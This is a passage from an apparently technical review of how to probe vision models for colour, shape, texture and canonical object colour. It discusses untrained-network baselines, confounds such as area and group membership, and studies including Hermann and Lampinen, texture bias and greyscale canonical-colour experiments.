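The probe's accuracy also depends on how the label is defined. It can be perfect if "red" means that the mean red value exceeds the mean green value by some amount, but the red mug on a green tablecloth remains a problem if "red" describes the main object.

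### Shape and category have no such shortcut

Averaging the patch vectors discards their arrangement. Shuffling the patches of a dog photograph leaves $\bar z$ unchanged, so a probe must give the original and shuffled images the same label.

Keeping the patch vectors separate doesn't solve the problem. Before the first layer, a linear function of the patch vectors is still a linear function of the pixels, and no such function can reliably distinguish shapes whose contrast varies. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let $x' = 1 - x$ be the negative of image $x$, with black and white exchanged. A linear score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ satisfies

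$$s(x) + s(x') = w^\top \mathbf{1} + 2b,$$

which is the same number for every image. To recognise a triangle and its negative, the probe needs both scores above zero, so the sum must be positive. To recognise a square and its negative as squares, it needs both scores below zero, so the sum must be negative. It can't satisfy both conditions, and at least one of the four pictures gets the wrong label. On a set made of such groups of four, a linear probe on pixels can't exceed 75 per cent, where chance is 50.

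A network with nonlinear steps can overcome this limit even if its weights are random, so the untrained baseline for shape may be well above chance. Only an experiment can show how far above. Recognising a category requires more, because dogs, for example, vary in pose, size, lighting and breed.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) provide measurements for both in *Shape or Texture*. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small readout network on its last features to label every pixel of a photograph. One task used only the labels "object" and "background", while the other required the object's category. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over the labels and given as a percentage.

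| Weights of the frozen ResNet-50 | Readout | Object or background | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One layer | 48.0 | 6.1 |
| Trained on ImageNet | One layer | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Random | Three layers | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet | Three layers | 79.8 | 61.6 |

With the larger readout, random weights reach 73 per cent of the trained network's score on object outlines but only 10 per cent of its score on categories. The two extra readout layers add ten points to the random network's outline score, which shows how much of the task the readout itself can learn. The outline score of 58.0 should also be compared with a majority baseline. If background covered three-quarters of all pixels, a readout that always answered "background" would score 75 on that label and 0 on "object", an average of 37.5.

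The appropriate baseline therefore depends on the label:

| Label | What might predict it without training | Baselines to report |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an image or patch | Mean red, green and blue | A probe on those three averages, and an untrained network |
| Texture | Local contrast and edge directions | A probe on simple filter outputs, and an untrained network |
| Shape | Area, outline length, orientation, position | A probe on those measurements, and an untrained network |
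| Object category | Typical colours and backgrounds | A probe on colour averages over a coarse grid, and an untrained network |

For image colour, the pixel baseline may already be near 100 per cent, whereas for category both baselines should be low.

### Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared colour, shape and texture directly. They made their own images because these features occur together in uncontrolled ways in photographs.

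Each image in their Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew each shape within a 128 by 128 pixel square, rotated it by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and placed it at random in a 224 by 224 pixel image. They rotated the textures independently and made each one recognisable within a 10 by 10 pixel region. The full set has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images, from which they took training sets of 3,430.

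The Navon set is named after the psychologist David Navon. In each image, many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The 3,250 images cover every pair of different letters at five positions.

The validation images always included values of the other features that were missing from training. For example, a network learning to name colours might see no squares, triangles or circles in training and then have to name their colours in validation, so memorising that a particular triangle was red would not help. After these exclusions, seven values of each Trifeature property remained as labels, so chance was 14.3 per cent. For the Navon letters, 23 values remained and chance was 4.3 per cent.

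They trained linear probes on two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, which slide small filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches. In the untrained networks, the probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape came next and texture last in both networks, both significantly above chance. With the Navon letters, probes identified both the large and the small letter more than 60 per cent of the time on the untrained AlexNet, and about 25 per cent of the time on ResNet-50.

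Accuracy fell for every feature in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. This may be partly because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 units for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, which gave the probes far fewer inputs than at the convolutional layer. They also chose each probe by its validation accuracy, from 36 combinations of settings and over 250 passes through the data, which probably makes the absolute scores slightly too high. The 60 per cent accuracy is about fourteen times chance, so neither problem affects the main finding that a shape probe can do very well on a network that has never learned anything about shapes.

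### What training strengthened and weakened

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one feature and repeated the probing. The target feature became easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100 per cent in the untrained network. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although they stayed above chance. A probe for colour on a network trained to classify shape can therefore beat chance while scoring below its untrained baseline. In that case training has made colour less accessible, but a comparison with chance alone would suggest that training had taught the network about colour. If the untrained score is already perfect, comparing the trained score with it can only show a loss.

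In real photographs, several features often predict the same label. To imitate this, Hermann and Lampinen made image sets in which two features always occurred together, so either was enough to solve the task. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. They trained the probes on images where the features were independent, because otherwise a shape probe could have succeeded by detecting colour.

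When two features each predicted the label perfectly, one was always much more decodable than the other after training. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. With shape and texture, shape was more decodable. At some layers, the less decodable feature even scored lower than it had before training. The more decodable feature in each pair had also been the more decodable one before training, which suggests that training favours whichever feature is easiest to extract at the start.

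In another series, one feature determined the label and a second matched it between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. The second feature mostly stayed at or fell below its untrained level, and the size of the drop depended surprisingly little on the correlation. It rose slightly above its untrained level only when the match reached 90 per cent.

Networks may even rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen tested this on strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each string held an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half held a difficult one that required checking whether exactly one of two digits was 1. When the difficult feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time and the easy one only 80 per cent, a small network still relied mainly on the easy one. Probes could decode the difficult feature reliably only when the network was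 using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

They also compared whole representations. For each network, they measured how much the activations differed between every pair of images, then correlated these differences across networks. Two untrained networks correlated at 0.62, the same as two networks trained on shape, while two trained on texture correlated at 0.41. Networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they did networks trained on another task. High similarity between two models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same features.

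### Which random network to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons with random networks should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many tests without correcting for the number.

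The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Many directions in the activations correlated with the label at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a simple probe did better than chance. The standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to deal with, because a probe can do much better than chance on a trained network and still do no better than on a random one. A plausible explanation for the probe's success, similar to the mean-colour derivation, is that averaged random word vectors still reflect which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" help predict the label.

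Explanations of image classifiers can fail in the same way. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to show which pixels drove a decision. They trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could only guess on new digits. Many methods still produced maps that traced the digit. A map can look right because it follows the edges in the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

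Full randomisation is only one of the comparisons that *The Dead Salmons* recommends. Re-randomising a single block shows whether training that block mattered, and partly trained copies show when a feature became decodable. Another proposal, rotating the activations at random, is useless for the accuracy of linear probes. If $Q$ is a rotation, the probe can rotate its weights as well, and

$$(Qw)^\top(Qh) = w^\top h.$$

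The scores and the length of $w$ stay the same under rotation, so even an L2 penalty makes no difference. Rotation is a good control for a different claim, that a particular unit of the network represents red.

A random network's score also depends on which random weights it gets, so a researcher should probe several copies with different weights. As with shuffled labels, a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 19 copies.

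### Shape in networks that classify by texture

Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, but Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite in larger networks in a well-known 2019 study. They used an image-editing technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. People mostly identified this image as a knife, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified it as an elephant. Researchers came to call this tendency texture bias.

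Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked whether such networks had lost the shape altogether. They used 1,200 of these conflicting images, with 16 shape classes and 16 texture classes, so chance was 6.25 per cent. When their AlexNet gave either the shape or the texture as its answer, it chose the shape 37.5 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50 the figure was 28.4 per cent. Linear probes on the last convolutional layers gave a different picture:

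| Network | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Answers by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 28.4% |

Shape was therefore highly decodable in networks that mostly didn't use it to classify images. It became less decodable in later layers, which suggests that the final stages of classification discard some shape information.

AlexNet's higher score for shape (77.9) than for texture (65.6) does not show that it represents shape better. Nobody knows how accurately an ideal observer could identify either one in these images, so Hermann and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons. Navon letters suit them better because the large and small letters come from the same alphabet. The images in the AlexNet comparison were made from only 160 pictures of objects, so each picture recurs about seven times with different textures. A researcher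 who reuses these images should keep all versions of a picture on the same side of the train-test split, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising the picture.

The bias depends heavily on the training data. Hermann and colleagues added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images, cropped them less severely and trained for longer. The share of ResNet-50's answers based on shape rose from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent, with no change to its architecture.

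Islam and colleagues estimated how many of ResNet-50's 2,048 final dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture. They made pairs of images that shared a shape but not a texture, and others that shared a texture but not a shape. If a dimension takes similar values for both images in same-shape pairs, it presumably encodes something about shape. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images' values across pairs, the mutual information between those values is at least $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, assuming the values are normally distributed. They summed the correlations for each feature and converted the sums into shares of the 2,048 dimensions, which gave 349 for shape, 692 for texture and the rest for neither.

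These figures are estimated shares, and the shape estimate has a high baseline. Islam and colleagues estimated 276 shape dimensions even for BagNet-9, a network whose features each depend on a window of only 9 by 9 pixels, which is too small for the outline of an object. The same-shape pairs are two versions of one photograph, so they also share layout and probably many small edges. The difference of 73 dimensions between the networks is therefore better evidence about extended shape than the 349. Training on stylised images, where texture no longer predicts the category, raised the shape estimate to 536 and cut the texture estimate to 477.

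### Recent tests of texture bias and shape recognition

All these results concern convolutional networks from 2021 or earlier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original experiment. They point out that its textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that the textures filled the background as well as the object, so the image contained much more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

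Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from 800 ordinary images in 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

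| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape. The evidence against a fixed texture bias is good, but the comparison between features is less secure because the edits differ in strength. By their own measures, a 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18 per cent of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter leaves about 52 per cent of the texture signal. Some of the gap between 27.6 and 79.5 may therefore arise because the filter removed less. They acknowledge that their edits reduce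 a feature without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparisons within a column are safer because every observer saw the same edits. In those comparisons, the CLIP model comes closest to people.

The results for colour fit the earlier argument about category. Every model in the table lost less than 8 per cent of its accuracy when colour was removed, and in further tests with only colour left, accuracy fell to almost nothing. But the pattern depends on the kind of image. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

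These experiments measure a classifier's answers, so they don't directly show what a probe could decode. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, examined both the answers and the internal vectors of multimodal models. They drew 2,000 images of regular polygons with three to eight sides, varying the size, rotation, fill colour and background. Nearly all of the 13 models named triangles and squares correctly, but most scored close to zero on heptagons. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

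To find the cause, Rudman and colleagues averaged each vision encoder's patch vectors for each image and checked which images had the closest averages. In LLaVA-OneVision, nearly all the nearest neighbours of a triangle were triangles. For heptagons, the paper's main text gives the share as 41 per cent and its appendix gives it as 52 per cent. Rudman and colleagues call the encoders "shape-blind".

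That conclusion is too strong, because even 41 per cent is more than twice the 17 per cent expected by chance with six equally common shapes. Nearest neighbours also depend on whichever properties change the vectors most. Suppose colour moves a vector by up to 10 units in one direction, while the difference between a heptagon and an octagon moves it by 1 unit in another. Most neighbours will then share a colour but not a shape, yet a linear probe could still separate the shapes perfectly. In the paper's own results, neighbours and answers are only loosely related. In LLaVA-OneVision, 82 per cent of a pentagon's neighbours were pentagons, but the model named only 54 per cent of pentagons correctly. It named 100 per cent of octagons correctly, although 52 per cent of an octagon's neighbours were octagons.

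Another result suggests that part of the problem lies after the encoder. Qwen2-VL was right at most 12 per cent of the time when asked directly how many sides a plain heptagon had, but 99 per cent of the time when told to reason step by step. Its encoder receives only the image, so the image vectors were the same in both cases. However, every picture in this test was a heptagon, so a prompt that merely made "seven" a more likely answer would have had the same effect. A linear probe on the encoder, tested on colours and sizes absent from the probe's training set, would provide clearer evidence.

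### What a shape probe must exclude

A probe can appear to recognise shapes when it is detecting a simpler quantity that differs between them. Area is the easiest such quantity to overlook. In a picture of a black shape on a white background, the mean brightness equals one minus the fraction of the image the shape covers. Mean brightness is a linear function of mean colour, so by the derivation above, a linear probe can recover area from a random first step.

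Regular polygons show how much this matters. If a polygon has $n$ corners on a circle of radius $R$, its area is

$$\frac{n}{2}R^2\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

A researcher who draws every shape to fit the same circle therefore gives each a different area. Rescaling them to equal areas creates a new difference, because the outline length $P$ and the area $F$ of a regular polygon always satisfy

$$\frac{P^2}{F} = 4n\tan\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

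| Shape | Share of the circle filled | Outline length at equal area (octagon = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 41% | 125 |
| Square | 64% | 110 |
| Pentagon | 76% | 105 |
| Hexagon | 83% | 102 |
| Heptagon | 87% | 101 |
| Octagon | 90% | 100 |

No choice of sizes can equalise both area and outline length across shapes. If sizes vary widely, neither measure alone identifies the shape, but the two together still do. To prevent this, a researcher needs irregular polygons, or shapes with jagged edges that lengthen the outline without changing the number of large corners.

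The table also suggests another explanation for the clusters in *Forgotten Polygons*. Triangles and squares differ clearly from the other shapes on both measures, whereas heptagons and octagons are almost the same. Rudman and colleagues link the models' failures to how rarely people write about heptagons. The overlap in the encoders could equally come from the shapes' geometry, in which case an untrained encoder should show it too.

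An upright square has only horizontal and vertical edges, so a filter for those directions could identify it. Random rotation removes this cue only if it covers enough angles. Hermann and Lampinen's range of 90 degrees is enough for a square, which looks the same after a quarter turn. An equilateral triangle needs 120 degrees, so with their range, triangles that start upright never point straight down.

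If the shapes were always in the same position, a probe could succeed by checking a few pixels, such as those where a square has corners and a triangle doesn't. Hermann and Lampinen avoided this by placing shapes at random. They don't mention matching the shapes for area or outline length, so some of the shape accuracy in their untrained networks may come from differences in those quantities.

A direct check is to fit a second probe to the suspected cues alone: area, outline length, position, and the amount of edge in each direction. If this probe identifies the shapes 70 per cent of the time and the probe on the model's activations reaches 75 per cent, the evidence that the activations encode shape is weak. Another test is to hold out a range of sizes or angles, similar to holding out whole classes for colour.

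### From drawn shapes to photographs

Synthetic images let researchers vary one feature while holding the others fixed, but they also simplify the feature. Trifeature has ten distinct colours, so a perfect score shows only that a probe can separate those ten. In a photograph, the pixels of a red mug may run from near-black in the shade to pink where the light reflects, and some may match those of a brown mug in bright light. Decoding the average colour of a drawn shape on a plain background is weak evidence of how well a model handles such cases.

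How easily each feature can be decoded relative to the others also depends on how the images were made. Shape was easier to decode than texture in Trifeature, while in the style-transfer images texture was easier than shape for ResNet-50 and harder for AlexNet. Larger shapes or coarser textures might change the order again. The order "colour, then shape, then texture" therefore describes results for particular images and networks, and shouldn't be treated as a general ranking for photographs.

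A model trained on photographs may fail on drawings because the drawings are unfamiliar. Islam and colleagues' readout for object categories, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, scored more than 50 on ordinary photographs. It scored 8.5 on stylised versions of the test photographs, which kept the objects' outlines but replaced their textures. From the stylised images alone, one might have concluded that the network encoded almost nothing about categories.

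A researcher can fit a shape or colour probe on synthetic images and test it, without refitting, on photographs that people have labelled for the same property. If the probe succeeds, that would be strong evidence that it detects the property itself, since it could not have learned correlations found in photographs, such as the one between redness and fruit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might encode the property differently in photographs, or the probe might have fitted a detail that exists only in the synthetic images.

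## Separating visible colour from knowledge about the object

Bananas in photographs are usually yellow. If a probe predicts "yellow" for one of these photographs, the activations may encode the colour of the pixels, or they may identify the fruit and the probe may have learned which colour goes with it. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a high score on ordinary photographs can't show whether the probe found a low-level feature or knowledge about a kind of object.

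### Surface colour and canonical colour

An object's surface colour is the colour it has in the image. Its canonical colour is the colour typical of its kind. An unripe banana's surface colour is green, but its canonical colour is yellow. A mug has no canonical colour. Psychologists often call canonical colour "memory colour" because people learn it from experience. Witzel and Hansen, in *Memory effects on color perception*, give the example of mailboxes, which Germans know to be yellow.

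To find out which of the two a probe tracks, a researcher needs images in which they differ:

| Test image | Answer if the probe tracks surface colour | Answer if it tracks canonical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | Yellow | Yellow |
| Blue banana | Blue | Yellow |
| Grey banana | Grey | Yellow |
| Blue mug | Blue | No consistent answer |

### Canonical colour in greyscale photographs

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva removed the surface colour of objects and tested whether probes could still predict their canonical colour. They combined object-colour pairs from an earlier dataset with Wikidata entries that list a single colour. Each of the 708 classes is labelled black, blue, brown, grey, green, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. They kept only photographs that clearly showed the object in its canonical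 colour, then converted them to greyscale.

Greyscale conversion removes hue but keeps brightness, which also carries information about colour. A common formula for the brightness of a pixel is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.$$

Converting a photograph to greyscale gives pure yellow a brightness of 0.89 and pure blue a brightness of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a probe could often still tell a yellow object from a blue one. To reduce this brightness cue, Chen and colleagues applied histogram equalisation, which replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank among the pixels of the same image. Afterwards, every image has roughly the same spread of dark and light values.

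The probes took as input the average of the patch vectors at each layer of five encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and ViT-MAE on images alone. The fifth, Swin-V2, is a vision transformer that processes the image in stages of decreasing resolution. The test classes were absent from training. The table gives the result at each encoder's best layer, in per cent.

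| Encoder | Accuracy on equalised greyscale | 95% interval | Drop from full colour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.5 | 38.4–44.6 | 34.9 |
| DINOv2 | 43.8 | 37.0–50.7 | 32.8 |
| SigLIP | 42.4 | 37.7–47.2 | 39.5 |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3 | 35.3–45.4 | 35.3 |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2 | 35.8–44.6 | 37.1 |

All five probes scored far above the majority baseline of 13.98 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the encoders means little, but training on text was clearly not necessary. The drop of 33 to 40 points shows that probes on ordinary photographs rely heavily on visible colour. Brightness also helped, since the DINOv2 probe scored 48.6 per cent without equalisation and 43.8 per cent with it.

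Accuracy also rose with model size, from 41.8 to 43.8, 46.0 and 48.0 per cent across four versions of DINOv2 ranging from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Four models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The reason for the rise is less clear, because larger versions both recognise objects better and produce longer vectors (1,536 numbers in the largest, 384 in the smallest), which give a linear probe more inputs.

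Three of the ten labels cause a problem for this method, because greyscale conversion doesn't remove black, white or grey. Only equalisation hides them, and it preserves the order of brightness within a picture, so a black cat on a grey sofa is still the darkest thing in the photograph. These labels cover 216 of the 708 classes. A probe that used brightness to get all of them right and answered "yellow" to everything else would score 43 per cent, about the same as the real probes. The real probes probably don't work in quite this way, since equalisation does obscure brightness, but overall accuracy can't rule it out, and the paper gives no breakdown by colour. Repeating the test on the 492 classes with the other seven labels, where the majority baseline would be 18 per cent, would show whether the probes depend on these three labels for their accuracy.

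### Recoloured objects

Chen and colleagues checked their greyscale method on Visual CounterFact, a set of recoloured pictures of objects with well-known colours. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues created the set for *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). They took some objects from a psychological survey in which participants listed the properties of everyday things, keeping those for which at least 30 per cent of participants had named the same colour. They then added objects from two image collections, using GPT-4o to supply the typical colours. After searching for photographs on white backgrounds and discarding poor ones, they had 575 objects, including 218 animals and 58 fruits or vegetables.

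Each object's new colour was chosen by asking a vision-language model what colour the object was and drawing at random from the five least likely answers, avoiding colours close to the original. A segmentation model then outlined the object, and only its hue was changed in the HSV colour system, with saturation and brightness kept the same. The result might be a blue strawberry with its usual texture and shading. Objects with almost no hue, such as black ones, needed hand-written rules.

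Chen and colleagues converted the original and recoloured versions of every picture to equalised greyscale. A probe for the new surface colour stayed close to its majority baseline on the recoloured pictures. Probes for canonical colour did much better than their majority baselines, and about equally well on the original and recoloured pictures. They could therefore predict "red" about as well from a greyscale strawberry that had been blue as from one that had been red.

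This is good evidence that the canonical-colour probes did not depend on leftover surface colour in these pictures. The original photographs alone could not have shown this, because the surface and canonical colours are the same in them. But the white backgrounds make the test easier than the main experiment. On pure white, every pixel of the object is darker than the background, so equalisation spreads the object over much the same range of greys whether it was originally light or dark. The main set doesn't restrict backgrounds, so an object there can remain visibly lighter or darker than its surroundings. The check therefore doesn't remove the doubt about black, white and grey.

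Golovanevsky and colleagues tested three vision-language models on the pictures. They asked either about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about that kind of object in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
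| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

On the original pictures, the models seem to have information about both the colour shown and the object's typical colour. On the recoloured pictures, visible colour strongly affects their answers about typical colour. Chen and colleagues tested visible colour instead, by showing greyscale photographs to three other models and asking for the colour of the object in the image. The models gave the expected answer, "gray", only 15 to 23 per cent of the time. Information about the object's typical colour may have influenced their answers, or they may just have a bias against answering "gray". Neither experiment shows where a model represents the two kinds of colour information, so researchers also need probes.

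### Agreement with the predicted object

If canonical colour comes from recognising the object, mistakes about the object should lead to matching mistakes about its colour. Chen and colleagues tested this with a second probe that names the object. Let $\hat o$ be the object it predicts, $g(\hat o)$ that object's canonical colour, and $\hat c$ the colour probe's answer. They counted how often

$$\hat c = g(\hat o),$$

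whether or not $\hat o$ was correct. In the later layers of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, the two agreed for about 55 to 65 per cent of test objects. ViT-MAE scored lower. Two unrelated sets of answers with this mix of colours would agree only about 10 per cent of the time.

The agreement is higher than the colour probe's accuracy, which never exceeded 44 per cent. When the object probe is right, the two agree only if the colour is also right, so these cases can contribute at most 44 percentage points. At least 11 of the 55 points, or 21 of the 65, must come from objects that the object probe misidentified.

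The colour probe can get those cases right just by learning the colours of similar objects. Suppose the object probe mistakes a lemon for a grapefruit. The colour probe was not trained on lemons, but it was probably trained on grapefruits labelled "yellow", because four-fifths of the classes are in its training data. If the lemon's vector lies close to the grapefruits' vectors, the colour probe will label the lemon "yellow" too, even if the encoder does not represent yellow things as alike.

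Training the probe with a random colour assigned to each class would show how much of the agreement arises in this way. Accuracy on held-out classes would then fall to chance, as explained earlier, but agreement with the predicted object might stay high, because the probe would give the misidentified lemon whatever colour had been assigned to grapefruits. If agreement did stay high, the 55 to 65 per cent would be evidence that similar objects have similar activations, which is not in dispute, and only weak evidence about colour.

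Chen and colleagues also found that layers with better object recognition tended to have better colour accuracy. This correlation adds little evidence, because both scores mostly rise with depth, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across twelve layers.

### Guessing the colour from the group

Under a split by class, as noted earlier, a probe can still guess an object's colour from its broader group, such as fruit. If $p(g)$ is the share of test classes in group $g$, and $p(c \mid g)$ the share of that group with canonical colour $c$, the accuracy of always guessing the group's commonest colour is

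$$a_{\text{group}} = \sum_g p(g)\,\max_c p(c \mid g).$$

Suppose a dataset has four groups of equal size, in which 40 per cent of flowers are pink, 35 per cent of fruit are red, 60 per cent of appliances are white and 45 per cent of mammals are brown. Guessing these colours from the group alone would be right 45 per cent of the time, more often than any of the five encoders' probes. The real figure depends on the dataset, but anyone with the class list could calculate it, and it would be a much fairer baseline than 13.98 per cent.

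Pokémon characters are one such group. Wikidata supplied so many that Chen and colleagues limited them to 50, favouring grey, brown and red ones to balance the labels. A probe could therefore use the drawing style to narrow the choice to a few colours. But these characters make up only 50 of the 708 classes, so this can't explain much of the total.

Chen and colleagues would not regard all of this as an error, since the link with object identity is explicitly part of what they are studying. They claim only that canonical colour is decodable *through* representations of objects. The results support that claim, but they don't show that an encoder represents bananas as yellow in addition to representing them as fruit.

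The same problem affects probes for many other properties. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested probes for 278 attributes, such as "is green" and "has 4 legs", on 1,854 objects from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. The attributes came from the McRae norms, the survey that also supplied objects for Visual CounterFact. Participants in such surveys omit many true attributes (they listed teeth for tigers but not for cats), so Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each attribute was a common trait of each object. They averaged an encoder's vectors over the photographs of each object and trained one linear probe per attribute.

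They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They subtracted from this the score that guessing at the right frequency would get. SigLIP scored 50.1 and an untrained SigLIP 15.4, so training accounts for most of the score, but a probe on random weights already scores well above chance. Gemma, a language model trained without images, scored 49.8.

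Since the photographs were in colour, the probes for colour attributes could use the pixels directly. Attributes such as taste aren't visible in a photograph, yet a probe on CLIP's image vectors scored 72.9 for "tastes sweet". Oneata and colleagues suggest that such probes may respond to something correlated with the attribute, in this case whether the object is food. Probes on CLIP and Swin-V2 also classified a tablecloth as having four legs, presumably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table.

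To see how common this was, they used the broad groups, or supercategories, that come with THINGS, such as "mammal" and "container". For every attribute they calculated the share of its objects that belong to a single supercategory, then correlated this share with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.594 for CLIP, so overlap with one group accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in scores between attributes. For the untrained SigLIP it was 0.339. Probes therefore tended to score higher where the shortcut was available, but the correlations don't measure exactly how often they took it, because attributes confined to one group may be easier for other reasons as well.

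In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut directly by holding out whole groups of objects. They used the same objects and the 211 attributes that could be divided suitably between training and test data. One split assigned objects at random. Another clustered objects with similar image vectors and kept each cluster together, and the strictest kept each of the 53 supercategories together. The scores are again F1 minus the guessing level.

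| Encoder | Random split | Clusters kept together | Supercategories kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |

Under the strictest split, the probes' scores fell by between a quarter and two-fifths. The scores' average correlation with overlap in one supercategory also fell, from 0.37 to 0.06, so the probes had largely stopped benefiting from that overlap. The remaining 25 to 33 points are better evidence that the encoders represent attributes in a way that carries over between unrelated things.

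The shortcut may not account for all of the loss. Keeping large groups together gives the probe less varied training examples and makes it harder to balance positive cases between training and test data. Swin-V2 may also be at a disadvantage in the cluster split, because Fircă and colleagues used its vectors to form the clusters. Even so, a drop this large is a serious warning for the greyscale experiments, which hold out single classes. Those experiments could be repeated with whole groups held out, without new images or a new encoder.

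### An encoder that has never seen colour

Chen and colleagues' encoders learned from colour photographs. Training may have placed bananas and lemons near each other partly because both are yellow, and a greyscale banana may then activate the same features as a yellow one. This could explain the 40 to 44 per cent, but the result could also arise because objects of the same colour tend to share shapes, textures and groups.

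An encoder trained only on greyscale images could separate the two explanations. It would learn about shapes, textures and kinds of object, but not that bananas are yellow, so a probe could predict canonical colour only from those other regularities. If a probe on this encoder also reached 43 per cent, those regularities would be enough to explain the original result. If the probe reached 25 per cent, and the encoder recognised greyscale objects as well as the ordinary encoder did, most of the 18-point difference would probably come from the ordinary encoder having seen colour.

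The control encoder would need to be trained on images without captions. CLIP's training texts contain phrases such as "a yellow banana", so a version of CLIP trained on greyscale images could still learn canonical colours from language. DINOv2 and ViT-MAE don't have this problem because they are trained on images alone. The comparison would slightly favour the greyscale encoder, since it would be tested on the kind of image it was trained on, so a lead for the ordinary encoder would be more convincing.

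The paper tests neither a greyscale-trained encoder nor an untrained one. Its only comparison of this sort uses blank images, in the experiments on complete vision-language models. An untrained encoder would be easier to add, and Oneata and colleagues' result for an untrained SigLIP suggests that the encoder's score may not be negligible.

### The grey banana in the brain

Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did, and one of their solutions would work well for encoders. It builds on a perception experiment in *Memory Modulates Color Appearance* (Hansen et al., 2006), in which people adjusted the colour of fruit in photographs with a grey background. According to Scientific American, all 14 participants made a banana slightly blue when they tried to make it grey, as if a truly grey banana still looked yellow to them.

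*Decoding the Yellow of a Gray Banana* (Bannert and Bartels, 2013) looked for this effect in brain activity. Eighteen people were scanned while they watched slowly rotating greyscale photographs of eight objects. Two objects were associated with each of four colours, such as a strawberry and a Coke can for red, and a banana and a tennis ball for yellow. The participants reported the direction of rotation and did not know the study's real purpose. Later they watched plain coloured rings.

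Bannert and Bartels trained linear classifiers on the brain activity produced by the rings, then tested them on the activity produced by the grey objects. In the nine participants whose visual areas the researchers had mapped individually, the classifiers predicted the object's canonical colour from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 34 per cent of the time. In the other nine, the figure was 30 per cent. Chance was 25 per cent.

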